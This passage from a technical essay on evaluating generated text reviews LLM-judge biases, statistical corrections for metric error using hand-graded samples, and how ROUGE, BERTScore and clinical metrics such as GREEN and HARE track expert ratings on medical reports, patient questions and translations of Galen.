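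Not every judge is lenient, however. In 10.8% of cases, the judge in *Beyond Case Law* rejected an answer that people accepted, and it made the opposite error in only 0.9%. It tended to reject answers that were true but not specific enough.

Giving the judge a reference helps only if the judge follows it and the reference is right. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced references with false ones and found that judges often ignored the false references when they conflicted with what the judges had learned in training. Ignoring the reference is a failure if the task is to apply an answer key, but it can be useful if the key is wrong. Feng and colleagues looked at 26 answers that were factually correct but labelled incorrect in the dataset. Judges that saw only the references scored them 0.29 to 0.34 out of 1 on average, while judges that also had retrieved facts scored them 0.65 to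 0.78.

The most pessimistic evidence about language models as graders comes from schools. Hardy combined 890 results from studies in which language models scored children's short answers to the same ten test questions. GPT-style models, which generate text one token at a time, agreed less with human scores than encoder-based models did. Agreement was also lower on reading questions than on science questions.

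The paper's headline gap of 0.37 between the two types of model is on a transformed scale. If encoders had a kappa of 0.78, the gap in kappa would be about 0.20. In four of the seven versions of the analysis, the confidence interval for the gap included zero, and Hardy advises readers to trust only the direction of the effects. Scoring a child's misspelt explanation against a rubric is also a different task from checking "Rome" against a reference answer, so I wouldn't take the paper as strong evidence against LLM judges for short factual answers.

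Hardy also found no sign that questions on which people agreed closely were easier for the models to grade, though with only ten questions, the study could have missed a moderate relationship. Still, developers shouldn't assume that a model will grade a question well just because people find it easy to grade.

### Correcting a metric with a hand-graded sample

A sample of human grades can correct the accuracy that a metric or an LLM judge reports. Let s be the share of correct answers it accepts, f the share of wrong answers it accepts, and θ the system's true accuracy. The reported accuracy p is then:

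p = sθ + f(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (p − f) / (s − f)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for LLM judges, and it works equally well for ROUGE with a threshold.

Suppose system A writes full sentences and system B is terse, so the metric treats them differently.

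| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy (θ) | 60% | 55% |
| Correct answers accepted (s) | 60% | 90% |
| Wrong answers accepted (f) | 10% | 20% |
| Reported accuracy (p) | 40% | 58.5% |
| Corrected with the system's own rates | 60% | 55% |
| Corrected with the average rates (75% and 15%) | 41.7% | 72.5% |

The metric scores B 18.5 points higher than A, although A is better by 5 points. The correction gives (0.40 − 0.10) / (0.60 − 0.10) = 0.60 for A and (0.585 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.55 for B. Using the same average rates for both systems increases B's false lead to 30.8 points. Shared rates can never fix a wrong ranking, because the correction then divides the gap between the systems by the same s − f. Developers therefore need to estimate the rates separately for each system.

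Lee and colleagues show that the rates can be reused on a new set of answers with a different share of correct ones, provided the judge's errors depend only on whether an answer is correct. That condition often fails. *BenGER* (2026) tested LLM judges on solutions to German legal problems. Their grades correlated with human grades for correctness at 0.76 on solutions written by people and 0.62 on those written by models. In the Portuguese study, the judge's average correctness rating was 0.52 above the human one for Gemini's answers and 0.23 above it for DeepSeek's.

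*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case much like the invented one. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. An LLM judge's grades put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and correcting them with shared rates put it 33 points behind. Correcting with separate rates gave an estimate near zero, but the interval ran from −64 to +53 points, too wide to be useful. The judge barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones (s − f was 0.09), and the correction divides by that small difference, which magnifies errors.

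Fiedler got better results from another method, PPI++. It starts from the accuracy in the hand-graded sample and uses the metric only to adjust for an unusually easy or hard sample:

θ = h + λ(p − pₕ)

Here h is the share of the sample that people marked correct, pₕ is the share of the sample that the metric accepted, and λ is larger when the metric is more informative. For system A, the best λ is 0.5. If people marked 57% of the sample correct, and the metric accepted 38% of the sample and 40% of all answers, the estimate would be 57% + 0.5 × (40% − 38%) = 58%. In the biology example, PPI++ put Gemma ahead, but by about 15 points instead of 4.8.

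The table shows the approximate 95% margins of error, in percentage points, if people grade 200 random answers from each system and the metric grades a very large number.

| Method | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Human grades alone | ±6.8 | ±6.9 |
| Correction formula | ±11.8 | ±6.9 |
| PPI++ | ±5.9 | ±4.9 |

For system A, the correction formula is worse than ignoring the metric and reporting the accuracy in the hand-graded sample. Lee and colleagues calculate that, even in the most favourable case, a judge that recognises right and wrong answers equally well has to be right about 85% of the time before the formula can beat human grades alone. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two replies, was good enough. In one of their examples, about 200 hand-graded answers are enough for an interval narrower than 10 points. But that example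 isn't a safe guide for other cases, because its corrected accuracy is 0%, which cuts off the lower half of the interval.

Even PPI++ can't reliably separate systems A and B with 200 grades each, because the margin on the difference is about 7.6 points and the true difference is 5. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take roughly 470 grades per system. Comparing the systems on the same questions can lower this number.

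None of these methods shows which individual answers the metric got wrong, and some decisions depend on knowing that. Feng and colleagues used exact match to choose rules for adjusting a model's stated confidence, which determines when the model should decline to answer. Exact match had rejected 48 of 115 correct answers and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. At a confidence threshold of 0.8, the chosen rules accepted 57 fewer correct answers per 100 than the model's unadjusted confidence did, and rejected only 8 more wrong ones. When they repeated the test on new questions, the harm was much smaller and could have been due to chance.

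## Specialised text: how far the metrics can be trusted

The metrics' problems with everyday answers get worse with technical writing. A short code can mean the same as a phrase, and one word in a page of routine wording can reverse a diagnosis. Researchers in medicine, botany and classics have compared the metrics with expert ratings, and the correlations range from about zero to fairly good.

### Codes, units and negated findings

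A cancer registry may record the site of a tumour as "Bladder NOS" (not otherwise specified) or as C67.9, the international classification's code for the same site. The code for the prostate is C61.9. The table uses the common tokeniser that replaces punctuation with spaces.

| Reference | Candidate | Correct? | ROUGE-1 F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bladder NOS | C67.9 | yes | 0 |
| Bladder NOS | Prostate NOS | no | 0.50 |
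| C67.9 | C61.9 | no | 0.50 |
| 1.2 cm | 12 mm | yes | 0 |
| 1.2 cm | 1.2 mm | no | 0.67 |
| enlarged heart | cardiomegaly | yes | 0 |

Every correct answer scores 0, and every wrong one scores at least 0.50. METEOR wouldn't help much, because WordNet has no tumour codes. An encoder trained on medical text may place "cardiomegaly" near "enlarged heart". But it's likely to split codes into fragments, as it does with decimals, so C67.9 may well be closer to C61.9 than to "bladder". As with units, it is safer to convert codes to a standard form before comparing them.

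Negated findings are very common in medical reports, since radiologists routinely list what they did not see. Suppose the reference is "No evidence of pleural effusion" (pleural effusion is fluid around the lungs).

| Candidate | Correct? | ROUGE-L F1 | METEOR (2005) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of pleural effusion | no | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Pleural spaces clear | yes | 0.25 | 0.10 |

The first candidate reports the opposite finding but contains four of the reference's five words. The second is a correct paraphrase but shares only "pleural" with it. Embeddings have a similar weakness with negation, as the medical phrases in the section on cosine similarity showed.

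In a longer text, the decisive word affects the score even less. If a 60-word report matches the reference except that it has "left" instead of "right", its ROUGE-L F1 is 59/60, or 0.98.

*CTest-Metric* (Sharma, Bejar and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of error on chest CT reports. A language model inserted one, two or several errors into real reports, mostly by changing the side of the body or a negation. Even with several errors, BERTScore fell by only about 0.02, while GREEN, a radiology score in which a language model counts errors, fell by 0.61. The researchers also tested generated reports with rewordings meant to keep the same meaning. The general text metrics fell by 1% to 49%, depending on the metric and the model that wrote the reports. Nobody independently checked the edits, so some of the rewordings may have changed the meaning.

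### Radiology and pathology reports

Sharma and colleagues also had clinical experts rate 175 CT reports written by seven models. BLEU, ROUGE, METEOR and BERTScore had Spearman correlations of 0.26 to 0.35 with the ratings, while GREEN reached 0.70.

These reports were not typical, though, because for each model the researchers picked the 25 on which eight metrics disagreed most. Experts tended to agree with GREEN when the metrics conflicted, but the gap could be much smaller on ordinary reports. There were also only two reviewers.

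The gap was smaller for PET scans, which show metabolic activity in the body. In *PETAR* (Maqbool, Lee and colleagues, 2025), five nuclear medicine physicians rated 116 pairs of lesion descriptions, one by a physician and one by a model, without knowing which was which. The Spearman correlation with their ratings was 0.59 for GREEN, 0.51 for BERTScore, 0.47 for ROUGE and 0.44 for METEOR. Each text described a single lesion, so candidate and reference were usually similar in length. However, the researchers excluded errors in measurements such as lesion size, which the model sometimes invented, so we can infer little from these correlations about whether a metric penalises wrong measurements.

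Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RadEval*, used error counts instead of ratings. Radiologists counted the clinically significant errors in 624 generated chest X-ray reports, three for each of 208 reference reports. A good metric should have a negative Kendall's τ with these counts, because higher scores should go with fewer errors.

Across all 624 reports, GREEN's τ was −0.18, which means that, ignoring ties, the report with fewer errors got the higher score in about 59% of pairs. ROUGE (−0.04), BERTScore (−0.03) and BLEU (0.03) were statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

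The simpler metrics did better when Xu and colleagues compared only the three candidates for the same reference. BERTScore's τ was −0.16 and BLEU's was −0.15, not far from GREEN's −0.20. On the short "Impression" section, which gives the radiologist's conclusions, ROUGE reached −0.22. A likely reason for the improvement is that references differ in length and number of findings, which affects both the overlap score and the opportunities for error, so a score of 0.4 may be good for one scan and poor for another.

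The most favourable evidence comes from dentistry. *Bridging the Skill Gap in Clinical CBCT Interpretation with CBCTRepD* (Wu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) studied reports on cone-beam CT, a three-dimensional X-ray of the teeth and jaws. The reports came from novice, intermediate and senior radiologists, a model, and radiologists who had edited the model's drafts. BLEU and ROUGE-L did respectably for metrics that only count shared words. They had Spearman correlations of −0.53 to −0.56 with clinicians' preference rankings, in which a lower rank is better.

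The correlations with radiologists' rankings were weaker, at −0.34 to −0.39. The metrics correlated more strongly with omissions (−0.45 to −0.48) than with incorrect statements (−0.32 to −0.36), probably because an omitted finding removes several matching words, while a wrong tooth number may change only one.

Average ROUGE-L rose with the radiologists' experience, as expected, from 0.28 for novices to 0.41 for intermediates and 0.54 for seniors. But the model scored 0.47, above the intermediates, although radiologists rated its reports as less useful in the clinic than the intermediates' reports (2.91 against 2.42, where lower is better). Wu and colleagues suggest that the model's template-like phrasing raised its overlap without making the findings correct.

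The metrics performed worst on pathology reports. For *HARE* (Kim, Ong and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini wrote 600 reports from images of tissue samples, and pathologists scored them from 0 to 5 against the original reports. The Pearson correlation with the pathologists' scores was 0.05 for ROUGE-L, 0.20 for BERTScore and 0.27 for METEOR. These figures exclude the 369 reports that scored 0, so they don't show whether the metrics could identify complete failures.

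### Questions with many good answers

Medical questions from patients can have several good answers that share few words. In *MORQA* (Yim, Ben Abacha and colleagues, 2025), doctors and other medical experts rated answers about skin conditions, wounds and general health. The researchers averaged each metric's Pearson, Spearman and Kendall correlations with these ratings. On the three English datasets, the average was 0.15 to 0.20 for ROUGE-L, 0.20 to 0.41 for BERTScore and 0.34 to 0.43 for three large LLM judges.

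BERTScore was sometimes competitive with the judges. On the English general-health questions, its 0.41 was within the judges' range of 0.37 to 0.43. On two of the three Chinese datasets, it did at least as well as the judges, which Yim and colleagues attribute to the shorter answers.

They also took one doctor's answer to each wound-care question and scored it against two other doctors' answers. They compared the results with the scores GPT-4o's answers received against all three doctors' answers.

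| Answers | ROUGE-L, English | Human score, English | ROUGE-L, Chinese | Human score, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 0.44 | 0.98 | 0.23 | 0.98 |
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.66 |

In Chinese, GPT-4o's ROUGE-L was more than twice the doctors', although people judged its answers to be much worse. GPT-4o was scored against an extra reference, which probably helped but is unlikely to explain so large a gap. If good answers by doctors score only 0.23 against each other, a low ROUGE-L is very weak evidence that an answer is bad.

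The metrics did only slightly better on botanical questions, although these have more definite answers. Nainia, Vignes-Lebbe and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond BLEU*, had one biodiversity expert rate 100 answers from a French-language system fine-tuned on plant descriptions. The Pearson correlation with accuracy was 0.29 for ROUGE-L and 0.32 for BERTScore. No metric correlated above 0.11 with correct use of botanical terms.

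Length was again a problem. In one example, the reference was "The hairs are white." The system gave a longer description of the same white hairs. The expert gave it full marks for accuracy, but its ROUGE-L was only 0.22.

The average accuracy rating was 4.74 out of 5, so there were few wrong answers on which to test the metrics, as in the Portuguese study of ocean questions. Nainia and colleagues also warn that wrong answers can score highly. That is true in general, but the answers in all three of their worked examples got full marks for accuracy, so their evidence better supports the claim that correct answers can score low.

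### Galen's Greek

A study of ancient medical texts shows how much a correlation can depend on how widely the translations vary in quality. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language*, Zainaldin, Pattison and colleagues (2026) tested translations of Galen, a second-century Greek physician. Three language models each translated ten passages from *On Mixtures*, a theoretical work with two published English translations, and ten from a book of drug recipes that nobody had translated into English.

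At least two specialists marked the errors in each of the 60 translations and agreed on how serious they were. A minor error carried 1 penalty point, a major error 5 and a critical error 25. The quality score was 100 minus the penalty points per 100 words.

Over all 60 translations, the Pearson correlation with the quality score was 0.75 for BERTScore, 0.53 for METEOR and 0.34 for ROUGE-L. Almost all of BERTScore's correlation came from the drug recipes.

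| Translations | Mean quality (standard deviation) | BERTScore | METEOR | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *On Mixtures* | 95.2 (4.8) | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| Drug recipes | 79.9 (26.2) | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.24 |

Two recipe passages full of rare mineral and plant names led to disastrous translations, and BERTScore gave these lower scores. Among the good translations of *On Mixtures*, no metric distinguished better from worse. Over all 60 translations, BERTScore's Spearman correlation, which depends less on extreme cases, was only 0.43.

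The narrow range of quality explains much of the difference, but perhaps not all of it. The range-restriction formula from the previous section would reduce a correlation of 0.85 to about 0.28, but the actual figure was −0.10. With only 30 translations per book, the remaining gap could be due to chance.

### What the better cases have in common

The table shows Spearman correlations between metric scores and expert judgement, with the sign reversed for dental rankings. The studies used different rating scales and samples, so small differences between the correlations mean little.

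| Text | ROUGE | BERTScore | Best field-specific metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dental scan reports, clinicians | about 0.55 | – | – |
| PET lesion descriptions | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.59 (GREEN) |
| Galen translations | 0.31 | 0.43 | – |
| CT reports chosen for disagreement | 0.26 to 0.35 | 0.26 to 0.35 | 0.70 (GREEN) |
| Patients' questions in English | 0.12 to 0.23 | 0.22 to 0.48 | – |
| Pathology reports | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.64 (HARE) |

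The metrics seem more reliable when the texts share a format. The dental reports all had the same two sections, and the PET model had been trained on descriptions like the references. With shared conventions, a difference in wording is more likely to reflect a difference in content.

However, the candidate has to follow the format as well as the reference. Pathology reports are fairly standardised, but ROUGE-L was almost useless when general-purpose models wrote the candidates.

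A wide spread of quality also helps. The dental reports in the Galen study were written by people ranging from novices to senior specialists, which probably made the reports easier to rank. Someone using a metric on new texts usually doesn't know their spread in advance, so a good correlation from another study may not carry over.

The number of acceptable answers also matters, as it did in the earlier tests of ROUGE-L on long answers. None of these studies varied one of these conditions alone, so it's hard to say which matters most.

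### Fine-tuning and the reference's style

A shared format can also mislead when only some of the compared models have learned it. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on examples from a field, which can teach it facts, the style of the examples, or both.

For *ECG-LLM*, Ahrens, Haverkamp and Strodthoff (2025) fine-tuned two Llama models on questions and answers about electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) that another Llama model had written from the specialist literature. They also tested retrieval, in which a model looks up relevant passages before it answers. The last two columns give each model's rank according to an LLM judge and a cardiologist.

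| Model | ROUGE-L | Multiple choice | Judge | Cardiologist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, fine-tuned | 0.38 | 88.2% | 2 | 3 |
| Llama 8B, fine-tuned | 0.36 | 84.3% | 5 | 5.5 |
| Llama 70B | 0.32 | 81.5% | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.30 | 81.7% | 1 | 1 |
| Llama 8B | 0.29 | 73.0% | 7 | 5.5 |
| Llama 8B with retrieval | 0.28 | 85.0% | 5 | 1 |
| Llama 70B with retrieval | 0.22 | 86.5% | 3 | 1 |

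ROUGE-L ranked the fine-tuned models first and the retrieval models last, while the cardiologist ranked both retrieval models joint first with Claude. The ROUGE-L ranking has a Spearman correlation of 0.07 with the multiple-choice ranking, 0.29 with the judge's and −0.55 with the cardiologist's. With only seven models, none of these is reliably different from zero. The cardiologist also wrote a separate set of 50 questions, 40 of them more complex than the training examples, so the rankings weren't all based on the same answers.

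The smaller Llama model allows a cleaner comparison because fine-tuning and retrieval raised its multiple-choice accuracy by almost the same amount, from 73.0% to 84.3% and 85.0% respectively, and the judge ranked the two versions equally. But fine-tuning raised ROUGE-L from 0.29 to 0.36, while retrieval lowered it slightly. If knowledge were the main cause of the higher overlap, retrieval should have raised ROUGE-L too, so most of the increase probably came from learning the style of the references.

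Fine-tuning also taught the models some facts. The fine-tuned 70B model had the highest multiple-choice accuracy, and the judge accepted about 50 more answers out of 417 from the fine-tuned 8B model than from the original. ROUGE-L can't separate this improvement from the change in style.

The PET study shows a similar pattern. Fine-tuning the M3D-RAD model raised its ROUGE-L from 0.30 to 0.45 and its GREEN score from 0.003 to 0.071. The study's own model, PETAR-4B, scored 0.52 on ROUGE-L and 0.257 on GREEN. The fine-tuned M3D-RAD reached 85% of PETAR-4B's ROUGE-L but only 28% of its GREEN score.

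In one example from Maqbool and colleagues, the reference describes mild activity in a lymph node in the left groin. Another fine-tuned model, MedGemma, described an intensely active lesion in a left rib, with an activity measurement and a slice number. Its answer was written like a real PET finding but gave the wrong part of the body.

### Metrics built for one field

Developers have tried to solve these problems with several kinds of metric that compare clinical content instead of all the words. Each kind misses different errors.

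**Lists of conditions.** CheXbert-based scores check whether two chest X-ray reports agree on the presence or absence of 14 conditions. In the RadEval test, these scores worked well for omitted findings (τ = −0.50 among reports on the same scan). But over all reports and all types of significant error, τ was 0.07, so higher scores went with slightly more errors. A list of conditions doesn't show where a lesion is or how severe it is. CRG, a similar score for CT reports, hardly changed when Sharma and colleagues had reports reworded, but it correlated negatively with the experts' ratings.

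RadGraph-based scores use a network to find the entities in each report (body parts and observations) and the relations between them, such as which observation belongs to which body part. The score is the F1 between the sets found in the two reports. It should ignore filler, but it depends on the network finding the same items in differently worded sentences. After rewording, the RadGraph score changed by between −42% and +69%. Its correlation with the CT experts was 0.53, higher than that of the general metrics, but it didn't track the error counts over all 624 RadEval reports.

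HARE applies the same idea to pathology. It extracts diagnoses, tissue sites, laboratory markers and the words that qualify them. It matches each term to the most similar term in the other report, much as BERTScore does with tokens. The score adds the F1 for terms to the F1 for relations. Kim and colleagues trained HARE's encoder further on a large medical vocabulary, so that related terms such as "lymphovascular invasion" and "vascular invasion" get similar embeddings.

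HARE's Pearson correlation with the pathologists was 0.61, compared with 0.44 for GREEN and 0.18 for GPT-4.1 as a judge. However, HARE does not explicitly handle negation or uncertainty, which is a serious gap in a metric for cancer diagnoses because "no evidence of malignancy" may match a report of malignancy.

**Error counting.** GREEN uses a language model with 7 billion parameters to list the findings that two reports share and the errors in the candidate. The score is:

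GREEN = matched findings / (matched findings + significant errors)

A report with four matched findings and one significant error scores 0.80. This score is easier to interpret than an overlap score, and a radiologist can check the list of errors. But routine findings still offset serious mistakes, so a report that matches 19 findings but misses a tumour scores 0.95.

GREEN also depends on its model finding the errors. Maqbool and colleagues warn that it can overrate plausible text with unsupported details. It is slow as well, taking about two hours to score the 600 pathology reports, compared with just over three minutes for HARE.

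The RadEval results suggest that all these metrics are weak at detecting some kinds of error. Among reports on the same scan, several metrics tracked omissions, but none significantly tracked invented findings, wrong locations or wrong severity. GREEN's τ for invented findings was −0.08. Some of these errors had fewer usable cases, so the test could have missed modest effects. Still, a metric with a field-specific name may not catch the errors that matter most in that field.

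### Uses the evidence supports

It is reasonable to use the metrics for screening when quality varies widely. Reviewers can start with the lowest-scoring texts, which in the Galen study would have been a good way to find the disastrous translations. A false alarm takes only some of a reviewer's time. One translation that the specialists scored 97.9 out of 100 had a BLEU of only 0.14, but a reviewer would have quickly seen that it was good.

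But reviewers shouldn't assume the remaining texts are safe. ChatGPT's translation of one recipe passage had 13 critical errors and a quality score of 0. COMET, a translation metric trained on human ratings, gave it 0.73, close to the book's average of 0.76.

Checking the source text for rare words may indicate translation quality better than a similarity score does, and it requires no reference translation. Zainaldin and colleagues found that the share of rare words in a Greek recipe passage had a correlation of −0.97 with translation quality. Without the two worst passages, the correlation was −0.71, which is still useful.

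The metrics are also suitable for regression checks, which test whether a new version of a system has become worse. Developers can run the same questions through both versions, keep the references and scoring software fixed, and compare the scores question by question. This avoids comparing scores across different references, which was a problem in the RadEval data. A sudden drop in scores is a good reason to read the answers, but it may only mean that the new version writes longer ones. A rise after fine-tuning is weak evidence of improvement, for the reasons the electrocardiogram study shows.

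The evidence doesn't support using ROUGE, METEOR or cosine similarity to choose between systems that write in different styles, to rank texts that are all fairly good, or to certify that a particular answer is correct. The report with "left" instead of "right" scores 0.98, and a threshold high enough to reject it would also reject almost every correct report. When an answer depends on a code, a measurement, a side of the body or a negation, a program should extract that item and check it separately, and an expert should check whatever the program can't.
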